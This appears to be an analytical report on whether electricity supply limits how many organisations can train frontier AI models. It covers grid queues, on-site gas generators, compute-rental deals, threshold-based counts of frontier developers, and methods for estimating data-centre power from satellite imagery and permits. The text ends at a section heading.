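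Proposed power plants also have to wait in a queue for a grid connection, and most are withdrawn. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13% of the generating capacity that applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was built. A long queue is therefore weak evidence of how much power AI companies will use. It can still delay serious projects, because planners also have to process speculative requests.

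### Generating power on site

The fastest way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to build a power plant at the data centre. Epoch AI notes that sites which do this almost always connect to the grid eventually, so on-site generation mainly lets them open sooner.

SpaceXAI has relied on this more than anyone else. It again used gas for its second large site, Colossus 2, including on the Mississippi side of the state line. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* describes eight converted General Electric jet turbines at SpaceXAI's data centre in Mississippi. Together they can supply up to 400 MW (50 MW each), about 40% of the 946 MW that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2. In July 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, also bought APR Energy, whose trailer-mounted gas and diesel generators can produce more than 1 GW. They could power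 the whole site if SpaceX used all of them there. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, xAI has also spent $2 billion on mobile gas turbines.

Colossus 2 also shows the drawbacks of gas turbines. They need an air quality permit, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, is challenging the permits for the Mississippi site. Parts are also scarce. Some turbine blades take 60 to 90 weeks to make, and SpaceX has begun to move their production in-house. Few other AI developers could buy a fleet of generators and start making turbine parts within two months of each other.

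A company without its own generator business can still buy turbines of this size. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Crusoe bought 29 GE Vernova turbines of 34 MW each. Together they can produce 986 MW, more than 80% of the campus's facility power.

New orders for gas turbines are the main problem, because worldwide orders exceed 100 GW and manufacturing capacity is an estimated 60 to 70 GW. Tom's Hardware gives an average US delivery time of six years, though it also mentions prospective orders for delivery in 2030 or 2031, which would mean a wait of four to five years. Smaller generators are easier to obtain but also have a backlog. VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site gas power, has about 7.5 GW of orders through 2030, according to Converge Digest. VoltaGrid expects an expanded factory in Texas to produce about 300 MW a month, enough at full output to fill those orders in a little over two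 years.

Anthropic seems to have avoided most of the wait for gas generators by taking over another company's order. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic is paying $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of generators. OnePWR Solutions, an equipment supplier in Texas, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed more financing. The generators should become available within the next two years. A new order placed today may take two or three times as long.

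The evidence for this deal is good but incomplete. Piper Sandler, the bank that advised OnePWR, said OnePWR had sold its power generation platform for $3.4 billion to an unnamed "frontier AI lab". The *Financial Times* identified the buyer as Anthropic, but neither company has confirmed it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026) notes that Anthropic's amended stock-market filing of 2 November doesn't mention OnePWR. Several headlines call the machines turbines, but LB.ua describes them as gas engines.

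On-site plants also need fuel. Anthropic warned investors that only some jurisdictions allow on-site generation and that it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in those places. TechRadar's *Anthropic is betting billions on natural gas generators* cites forecasts that gas prices in some markets will more than triple by 2030.

### Other ways round the queue

Grids have to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, and usually have spare capacity at other times. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those peak hours therefore needs fewer upgrades to connect. In May 2026 the Texas utility regulator allowed CyrusOne, a data-centre company, to run a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant, provided it can reduce its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. The same condition applies to two Crusoe data centres beside a wind farm, and the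 second must be able to cut its demand to zero. PJM has proposed a similar option called "non-firm" service.

Interruptions may delay a training run only slightly. A site that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose just over 1% of its computing time, far less than Beam's pretraining run lost to restarts and repeated work. Interruptions are a bigger problem for a site that serves customers, unless another site can take over.

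Batteries can cover such cuts, but a site without a grid connection also needs a source to charge them, such as solar panels. A 1 GW site uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, and a battery that can supply it for four hours stores a sixth of that. Some energy specialists argue that private networks of panels and batteries could power AI sites quickly. Horton agrees for sites of about 100 MW but not for gigawatt sites, because a private network that large needs the same high-voltage transformers as the public grid.

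Bitcoin miners already have the large grid connections that AI companies want. WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) reports that TeraWulf, which builds mining sites, is working with the London company Fluidstack on data centres in Texas and New York. Anthropic is also building with Fluidstack in both states, but hasn't disclosed whether these are the same projects. Miners usually have to replace much of the building, because AI chips need better cooling and networking than mining machines do. The number of mining sites is also limited, and few have a grid connection close to a gigawatt.

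Contracted grid power now has a market price. In August 2026 Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI hosting, bought a company with agreements for 440 MW from an Oklahoma utility. According to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the seller, Core Scientific paid about $444 million, or roughly $1 million per megawatt. It plans to lease about two thirds of the total power at its Oklahoma campus to tenants. At that ratio, 440 MW would give tenants about 290 MW, enough for a training run of Astra's estimated size.

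Google bought a power developer, Intersect, for $4.75 billion, according to Dallas Innovates' *TPG Rise Climate Completes $4.75B Sale of Intersect to Google*. A company without that kind of money can rent chips that already have power. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, and LB.ua reports that its monthly payments should reach $3.1 billion by the end of 2026. SpaceXAI's rush to get Colossus 2 running has therefore also given a competitor more capacity.

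Developers can also build abroad, but a foreign site may have its own queue, and exporting the chips to some countries requires a licence. Epoch AI's database still consists mostly of US sites, so it is hard to judge how much capacity US developers have gained abroad.

### Electricity compared with capital

A site that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $526 million. At the $80 to $200 per megawatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, it would cost $0.7 billion to $1.75 billion.

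Building and equipping the site costs far more than powering it. In Epoch AI's model, the capital cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. Per gigawatt of facility power, the total is typically about $30 billion. Spread over five years, that is $6 billion a year, and electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds less than a tenth. Tripling the electricity price would raise the annual total by only about a sixth.

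Getting power sooner also adds little to the capital cost of a site. Core Scientific paid the equivalent of $1 billion per gigawatt for its contracts, about 3% of that cost. Anthropic's generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, or 7%. Paying this much makes sense for an AI developer if the alternative is to wait several years, and Anthropic's filing describes a similar strategy. The company secures data-centre capacity early, because it takes longer to obtain than chips but costs less, and commits to chips later, when it knows what it needs.

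In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic promises to pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centres require. This promise is easier to make when the upgrades are a small part of the bill. It doesn't yet fully apply to capacity that Anthropic leases in existing data centres (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*).

An organisation that can afford a gigawatt of chips can almost certainly afford the electricity to run them. But it may not be able to get that electricity where it needs it by the time it wants to train. For example, if no supplier has a transformer to sell, the organisation can't get one by next month at any price.

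### How many developers fit into 50 GW

Even if each developer can pay to bypass the queue, total supply could limit how many can do so at once. Suppose that US AI sites have 50 GW in 2030, a projection that Epoch AI and EPRI considered plausible. That would be enough for 25 frontier developers if each needed 2 GW, but only four if each needed 12 GW. The table shows how much the number depends on total supply and on each developer's needs.

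| Power for AI sites | 2 GW per developer | 6 GW per developer | 12 GW per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 GW | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 GW | 50 | 16 | 8 |

The 2 GW column is closer to the power for a single training run, and the 12 GW column to that for a whole fleet. The largest run in 2030 is projected to need 4 to 16 GW, which would leave room for between three and twelve such runs at once. But a run lasts only months, so several developers could use the same site in turn if its owner rented it out. Fleets run all year, and forecasts already give OpenAI and Anthropic 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. If fleets keep growing and a developer needs one that large to train at the frontier, a cap of four to eight developers is more realistic. Developers may not need such large fleets, however, because final runs account for a low share of research spending.

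The table also assumes, wrongly, that all developers are the same size and that nobody else uses AI data centres. If two leaders had 12 GW each, the remaining 26 GW would be enough for 13 developers with 2 GW each, or fewer if other companies used some of it.

More efficient chips help smaller developers catch up only if the leaders do not scale up too. If computation per unit of energy rises 40% a year, a training run that needs 2 GW in 2026 would need about 0.5 GW in 2030. Many more organisations could then do it, but it would no longer be a frontier run if the leaders had used the same chips to train a much larger model.

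The 50 GW projection could be too high or too low. US AI power would have to grow by about 58% a year to go from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, which would put it at roughly 8 GW at the end of 2026. The forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic alone add up to 10–12 GW. Unless much of that capacity is abroad, either the forecasts are too high or supply is growing faster than the projection. Horton cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that only a third of the 12 GW of US data-centre campuses planned for the year was under construction, which is a sign that the forecasts are too high.

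Utilities' plans are broadly consistent with 50 GW. Construction Owners' *Utilities Prepare for 39 GW Data Center Load* (2026) reports that investor-owned utilities are preparing to connect at least 39 GW of data centres, factories and other large customers. PJM alone forecasts 30 GW of growth from data centres between 2024 and 2030. Wood Mackenzie's 28% would be about 300 GW, but utilities can commit to serving a customer eventually without supplying the power by 2030.

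### Whether the grid will stop growth by 2030

TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that growth in power demand could stop new data-centre construction by 2030. It also reports a study by the insurance broker Howden, which found that data centres' power demand has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown by 2%.

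The "10x" in the headline appears to be the ratio of those two growth rates, which doesn't measure a shortage. Data centres made up 5% of total demand in 2025, so 19% growth adds about 1% to the total each year, half of what a 2% expansion of the grid provides. If both rates continued, data centres would take up all of the grid's growth by about 2030. That would be a serious problem, but the 2% reflects what utilities built, mostly in years when they had little reason to build more, rather than the most they can build. The US power industry added 200 GW of new plants between 2000 and 2005, over four times the 45 GW that AI sites would need to add by 2030.

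*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but is slow to connect new sites and power plants to the grid. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Gillett blames rules that grid operators could change. Operators serve applicants in order of arrival, regardless of a project's value, and give no credit to sites that can cover their own needs for short periods. The Texas approvals for flexible campuses suggest that he is right about giving such sites credit, since a change in conditions was enough to let large sites go ahead.

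His argument works less well for PJM. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. In summer 2026, its auction for this capacity reached the price cap for the third time in a row but fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target. PJM therefore needs more power plants as well as better rules. Horton's concern about transformers and turbines also remains, because faster studies don't shorten the wait for equipment.

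Horton expects that, without much more investment now, AI growth could slow in the 2030s "without anyone deciding it should". That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but the number of frontier developers wouldn't necessarily fall. A general delay could hold back the leaders' largest projects and leave smaller developers closer to the frontier. However, when Anthropic takes over an order for generators, the total supply doesn't increase, so another buyer has to wait. If shortages persist, the companies that can pay most for early delivery will get a larger share of the new capacity.

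So far, power has gone to a more varied group of companies than one would expect if electricity limited who can train frontier models. According to the investment bank TD Cowen, Fluidstack leased more US data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2025 than Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, and only Oracle and Google leased more. But Google was backing Fluidstack's projects with TeraWulf, and much of Oracle's capacity was for OpenAI. A small company can obtain hundreds of megawatts within a few years if it has a rich backer or tenant. Without one, it would struggle to pay for the chips even if the power were available.

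## Who counts as able to train a frontier model

The fourth premise is that an organisation without its own source of power is shut out of frontier training. OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples because they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). How much this weakens the premise depends on whether newcomers can also rent hardware and on which organisations count as frontier developers.

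### Building, renting and training

Building a large site, renting one, and training a frontier model on it are separate abilities. Building takes land, power and chips, renting takes money and a willing owner, and training takes researchers, software and data. The table compares several organisations, using public estimates of their largest training runs.

| Organisation | How it gets computing power | Largest run with a public estimate (FLOP) |
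|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Builds sites, rents some out | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all of it | 1.5e26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all of it | 6.4e25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | Builds sites, rents some out | 5.0e25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Build sites, rent much out | None above 1e25 |
| Reflection | Rents | 3.3e24 (Beam, pretraining only) |

SpaceXAI's first large site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, shows how these abilities can be split between organisations. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and in May Anthropic announced that it would take over the site's entire capacity. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the deal covers 300 MW and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, available within the month. A new grid connection of that size could have taken years.

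Anthropic seems to have paid a lot for the speed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e per hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed in their study of research spending. Anthropic can afford such prices. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

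There are two accounts of why SpaceX gave up the site, and both can be true. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) records Musk's statement that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

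Colossus 1 was probably good enough for training earlier models but a poor fit for a larger run across several sites. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* goes too far in claiming that SpaceX couldn't use the site to train Grok, since the article itself calls Colossus 1 Grok's original cluster. The site mixes different GPUs, and when these work on the same training step, the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Epoch AI's study of a 10 GW run on 23 sites assumed the same chip everywhere, so linking existing sites may be harder than the study suggests.

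A mixture of chips matters less for serving customers, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers, and Capacity, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic doubled the usage limits for its coding product on paid plans. Leasing Colossus 1 can still help Anthropic's training if it frees chips elsewhere.

Developers that rent computing power also depend on the companies that own it. Musk said SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", and Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Anthropic has reduced this risk by renting from several companies. Its agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026.

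Amazon and Microsoft own some of the largest sites, but neither has a model on Epoch AI's June 2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI searched for Microsoft models in particular because Microsoft clearly had enough hardware. Either company might be able to train a frontier model if it kept more of its capacity for itself, although contracts with tenants could prevent this for years. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of the two companies' own efforts. They are best counted as potential frontier developers until there is evidence of a large training run.

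### Whether newcomers can rent

Reflection is a better test of the premise than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has far less money. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. At Denain and Wu's prices, that would rent about 68,000 to 137,000 H100s. A training run of Grok 4's size needs 54,000 over nine months at 40% utilisation, so the contract could be large enough. At $5.70 an hour per H100, Reflection would get only about 36,000, too few for that run.

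Reflection would also have to use the chips much better than it did for Beam. If utilisation and lost time were the same as in Beam's pretraining, the same run would need about 156,000 H100s, more than the contract would buy at any of these prices. The site would have enough power.

Other newcomers have announced supply deals that sound larger. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, two start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives, have agreements with NVIDIA for its Vera Rubin systems. The Thinking Machines agreement covers at least 1 GW, starting in early 2027. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and someone still has to find most of that money, as well as the electricity, before there is a working site. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of Thinking Machines' future capacity for this reason.

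FutureSearch's other forecasts are also well under a gigawatt. Its median is 0.12 GW for Reflection and 0.21 GW for Discovery Loop, which former Google researchers launched in August 2026. It also gives about a 25% chance that another company hires away Reflection's team. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, enough to build and equip only about 27 MW at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, and by mid-October it had announced no computing contract of a stated size. Several of these companies rent from cloud providers. Google supplies both Discovery Loop and Ineffable Intelligence, another new laboratory, and also competes with them.

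A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad would be harder to classify. Suppose it trains a model in Malaysia on chips that a local company owns. A list of sites would record the capacity in Malaysia under the owner's name, while a list of models would count a Chinese developer. The developer would need no power in China, but export controls could end the lease even if electricity was plentiful. Money may also be a limit, since China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

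The fourth premise is therefore false as it stands. A weaker and more plausible version is that when power is scarce, owners of sites that already have it can charge more, which shuts out developers that can't pay. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. It attributes the rise to tight supply and to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, so electricity may be only part of the cause.

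### Fixed and relative thresholds

Measuring whether scarce power has reduced the number of frontier developers requires deciding how large a training run must be to count. Laws generally use a fixed threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. State laws in California and New York use 1e26 FLOP. The alternative is a threshold relative to the largest run so far, such as a tenth of its computation.

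*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would meet each kind of threshold. It assumes that the computation used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training computation among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

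| Year | Above 1e25 FLOP, total by year end | Above 1e26 FLOP, total by year end | Within tenfold of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed-threshold totals rise partly because they are cumulative. But the number of new models above 1e25 each year also rises, because more computation becomes available while the threshold stays the same. The medians imply 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

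The relative count stays almost flat because the growth cancels out. Let T be the computation that goes into training released models in a year, and let the largest run use a share s of it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of T between them. If those models are on average a fraction c of the size of the largest, their number is

n = 0.9T / (c × sT) = 0.9 / (c × s)

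T doesn't appear in the result. With s at about 0.16, Kumar and Manning's median, and c at 0.4, n is about 14, close to their forecast.

The flat forecast therefore depends on their assumption about the largest run's share, which they let vary between about 5% and 50%. They point out that at most two developers could train a run that large if the share is 50%, and at most 20 if it is 5%. They expected more developers to join, so they gave lower shares more weight than in their test on past years. If scarce power instead allowed one developer to use half of all training computation, which the forecast can't rule in or out, the same formula would give only four or five models within a factor of ten.

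Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) took a similar approach and projected about 30 models above 1e26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its median projection for 2030 was 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest, with 3 and 56 in its more extreme scenarios. Epoch AI also checked how much power all these runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI reduced its assumed spending on the largest run.

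### How the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and all the observed counts fell within their 90% intervals. This only weakly supports the method, because they had fitted it to data from the same years. The observed relative count also varied more than in their forecast, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

Newer data is a better test, though it covers only part of 2025. The forecast looks good for models above 1e25. Epoch AI knew of 24 at the end of 2024 and 33 by June 2025. Another nine in the second half of the year would make 42, close to the median forecast of 45.

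The forecast for 1e26 FLOP is harder to judge. Epoch AI's June list had two models at that scale, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 later became the third. Three is the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. GPT-6 Astra is probably the fourth, if the rough estimate of 8.6e26 FLOP is anywhere near right, but the forecast for the end of 2026 is 12 to 38. Either developers have trained fewer models of this size than Kumar and Manning expected, or they have trained them without disclosing enough for an estimate. Public data can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, though the second must account for some of it.

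For the relative count, four models released in the first half of 2025 had estimated training compute within a factor of ten of Grok-3's. Google and OpenAI released up to five others that may qualify but have no estimate. At that pace, the full year would bring 8 to 18 models, consistent with the forecast of 7 to 25.

A relative count can also rise without any newcomer catching up with the leader. Grok 4's training run was still the largest known a year after the model's release. While the largest run stays the same size, other developers can come within a factor of ten of it even if their own runs grow slowly. The count is easiest to interpret alongside the size of the largest run.

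### How many developers there are

The number of developers matters more here than the number of models, because one developer can release several models. The next table uses Epoch AI's June 2025 list. Its last column shows the IT power needed for a training run exactly at the threshold, assuming 100 days on H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Models | Developers | IT power |
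|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | 33 | 12 | 4 MW |
| Within tenfold of Grok-3 | 4.6e25 | 6 | 5 | 20 MW |
| US state laws | 1e26 | 2 | 2 | 42 MW |
| Within threefold of Grok-3 | 1.5e26 | 1 | 1 | 65 MW |

The number of developers counted from the same list ranges from one to twelve. The twelve are Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Saudi Aramco, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The five within a factor of ten are xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Epoch AI tracks the same five as the largest users of AI chips.

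A great many organisations can power a 4 MW run, so a growing count above 1e25 is almost no evidence of whether power limits frontier training. Even the tenfold rule currently requires only about 20 MW. If the largest runs draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, as Epoch AI and EPRI projected, a run a tenth as large would draw 0.4 to 1.6 GW with the same chips and run length. Electricity could then plausibly keep a developer below the threshold. A relative rule is therefore better for this question, ideally with results for both a factor of ten and a factor of three.

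Small changes in the estimates could alter all these counts, because some developers are close to the thresholds. Inflection's models are listed at exactly 1.0e25, and Huawei's and Saudi Aramco's at 1.1e25. Meta is within a factor of ten of Grok-3 only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI made its preliminary estimate. Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26, falls just short of a third of Grok-3's computation, but Epoch AI's range for it, 5e25 to 2e26, includes values above a third.

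Many of the estimates are also indirect. When a developer publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI often infers the training computation from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose training computation was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5e25 when the true figure was 7.9e24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch AI named another 22 models that might be above 1e25, but it couldn't place them with confidence.

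Whether a model passes a compute threshold can also depend on which stages count as training. Beam's pretraining took 3.3e24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 1e25, but its reinforcement learning used more than twice as much GPU time. If the GPUs had done as much computation per hour in both stages, the total would have been just over 1e25 FLOP. They probably did less per hour during reinforcement learning, because generating text usually uses less of a chip's computing capacity than pretraining does.

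When the list is updated, the count depends on which models have public estimates. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the tenfold threshold is 5e25, and Google qualifies only because the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, is exactly 5.0e25. With Astra at 8.6e26, the threshold rises to 8.6e25, and only Anthropic and SpaceXAI have a run with a public estimate that high. OpenAI's highest public estimate is 6.4e25, for GPT-4.5, so it qualifies only through the rough figure for Astra. Google and Meta would drop out of the count even if they had since trained much larger models without public estimates. Five remains the most reasonable count under the tenfold rule, because Google and Meta still have some of the largest supplies of AI chips.

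Some of Epoch AI's other definitions are less suitable for this purpose. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training computation when it was released. This threshold rises as training runs grow, but the definition always counts five models, however many developers could train one. Epoch AI also ranks models by performance on an index of capabilities. GPT-4 led that index for about a year, and no later model has led it for much more than three months. These changes of leader show strong competition, but a better training method can cause them without any extra computing power.

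### Why a drop in model counts is not an exit

An incomplete year in published model counts can make it look as if developers are leaving. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports 30 models in 2022, 121 in 2023, 168 in 2024, 164 in 2025 and 23 in 2026, based on Epoch AI's data. The last figure is 86% lower than the 2025 count, but Akimitsu warns that it runs only through July. At the same pace, the full-year count would be about 39.

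Even that figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI adds many models to its data long after their release. In 2024 Epoch AI counted over 40 models from 2023 with more than 1e23 FLOP, but Akimitsu's series has 121 for that year. If the 2026 count also tripled, the annual pace would be nearly 120. This correction is rough, but late additions could explain much of the remaining gap. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fitted data because of such delays.

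The 2026 count also depends on when the data was last updated. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data too, had 2026 figures only up to 7 March when it was archived in April. If most of Akimitsu's 23 models come from those first nine or so weeks, the annual pace is nearer 130, even without later additions. Our World in Data also warns that the search may have missed proprietary and secretive models.

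The leading developers are especially hard to track because they disclose less. On the June 2025 list, Epoch AI rates the estimates for nine models as high-precision, and none of those models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no figure. A developer that stops publishing details can disappear from a count based on training computation while it is training its largest model yet.

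Akimitsu calls the models in his series "frontier models", but the series includes 168 in one year, which suggests a much lower threshold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 1e23 FLOP in May 2025, and 33 above 1e25 FLOP a month later, so the threshold for the series must be close to 1e23 FLOP. A training run of that size needs about 29 H100s for 100 days and around 42 kilowatts of IT power, so a shortage of electricity would be very unlikely to stop organisations from training such models.

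## Public datasets of training sites

Developers can keep secret how much computation they used to train a model, but a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide because it covers a large area, needs permits from local authorities and takes a year or more to build. Lists of training sites can therefore fill some of the gaps in lists of models. The site lists are also incomplete, and most of their figures are estimates.

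### The main datasets

No single public database covers all data centres, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes. The most detailed one for AI is Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), which began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers hub. It estimates each site's power, computing capacity and cost, and gives a dated history of construction. Anyone can download the data and reuse it with attribution.

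Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they run AI chips, share a hardware owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 km. The buildings don't have to be networked together, so a single training run may not be able to use a site's full capacity.

Epoch AI also has an older dataset, GPU Clusters, which relies mainly on company statements and news reports. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses satellite images to track 93 large AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The website computecompute.org collects permits and other government approvals, and UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes where its records come from. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a much larger dataset that tracks 5,000 facilities, according to Data Center Richness' *Data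 Centers 2026* (2026).

| Dataset | What it records | Coverage | Updates and access | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data-centre hub | Power, computing, cost, owner, user and construction history | 99 sites, about 46% of world AI computing | As Epoch AI verifies sites; free with attribution | Smaller sites, sites outside the US, tenants |
| Epoch AI's GPU Clusters | Performance, power, cost, owner and location | Over 500 clusters, 10–20% of world performance | Last updated March 2026; free with attribution | Clusters that nobody has announced |
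| IEA satellite tracking | Capacity of large AI data centres | 93 sites, 17 GW in September 2026 | Totals in IEA reports | Totals don't show owners or users |
| computecompute.org | Permits, land ownership and environmental compliance | Permit sources for California, Virginia and Ireland | Free to view; source licences vary | Places without online records |
| SemiAnalysis | Facilities worldwide, from permits, property records and power use | 5,000 facilities | Paid | Outsiders can't check the full data |

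### How Epoch AI finds a site

Epoch AI first looks for data centres in company announcements, news, social media and other databases. News reports, for example, placed some Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, but didn't give an exact location. Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county in Google Earth and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

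While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centres they had not known about. They mostly prioritise the sites with the most computing capacity. They include a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so most of the hub's projections reach no more than two or three years ahead.

From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Three features in combination usually distinguish it:

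- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on the roof. It consists of rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form a regular row beside the building. They have exhaust stacks but no large fans.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

These signs vary between countries. Substations in China are often indoors, and the Federation of American Scientists found that some in the United Arab Emirates are too, possibly because of the heat. According to its report, analysts can identify the main features in images at 50 centimetres per pixel, but need better than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on a chiller. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

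Permits can include details that the images don't show. An air quality permit usually lists each backup generator and its capacity. Companies often install enough backup to run the whole site, so adding up these capacities gives an estimate of the site's peak power. This works less well for the largest new sites, which increasingly have much less backup than they need to run at full power. If a site has gas turbines, the permit application may also contain blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

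### From cooling units to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

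Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead covers heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), usually 1.2 or 1.4.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows that cooling capacity can be estimated accurately from satellite images. The images show seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the same equipment lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts. The permit's figure therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is less than 1% above the model's result. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, the building's IT power would be between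 175 and 211 MW if its peak PUE were 1.2.

Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building at the Stargate campus in Abilene. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from its models of cooling and chips. Although Abilene is one of the best-documented sites, the estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, with the highest 37% above the lowest. For all eight buildings, the range would be 1,112 to 1,520 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building as the most reliable figure.

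The estimate can be much less accurate if Epoch AI misidentifies the equipment. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. An error this large is easy to notice, but one that inflated the estimate by 30% might not be.

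### From megawatts to chips

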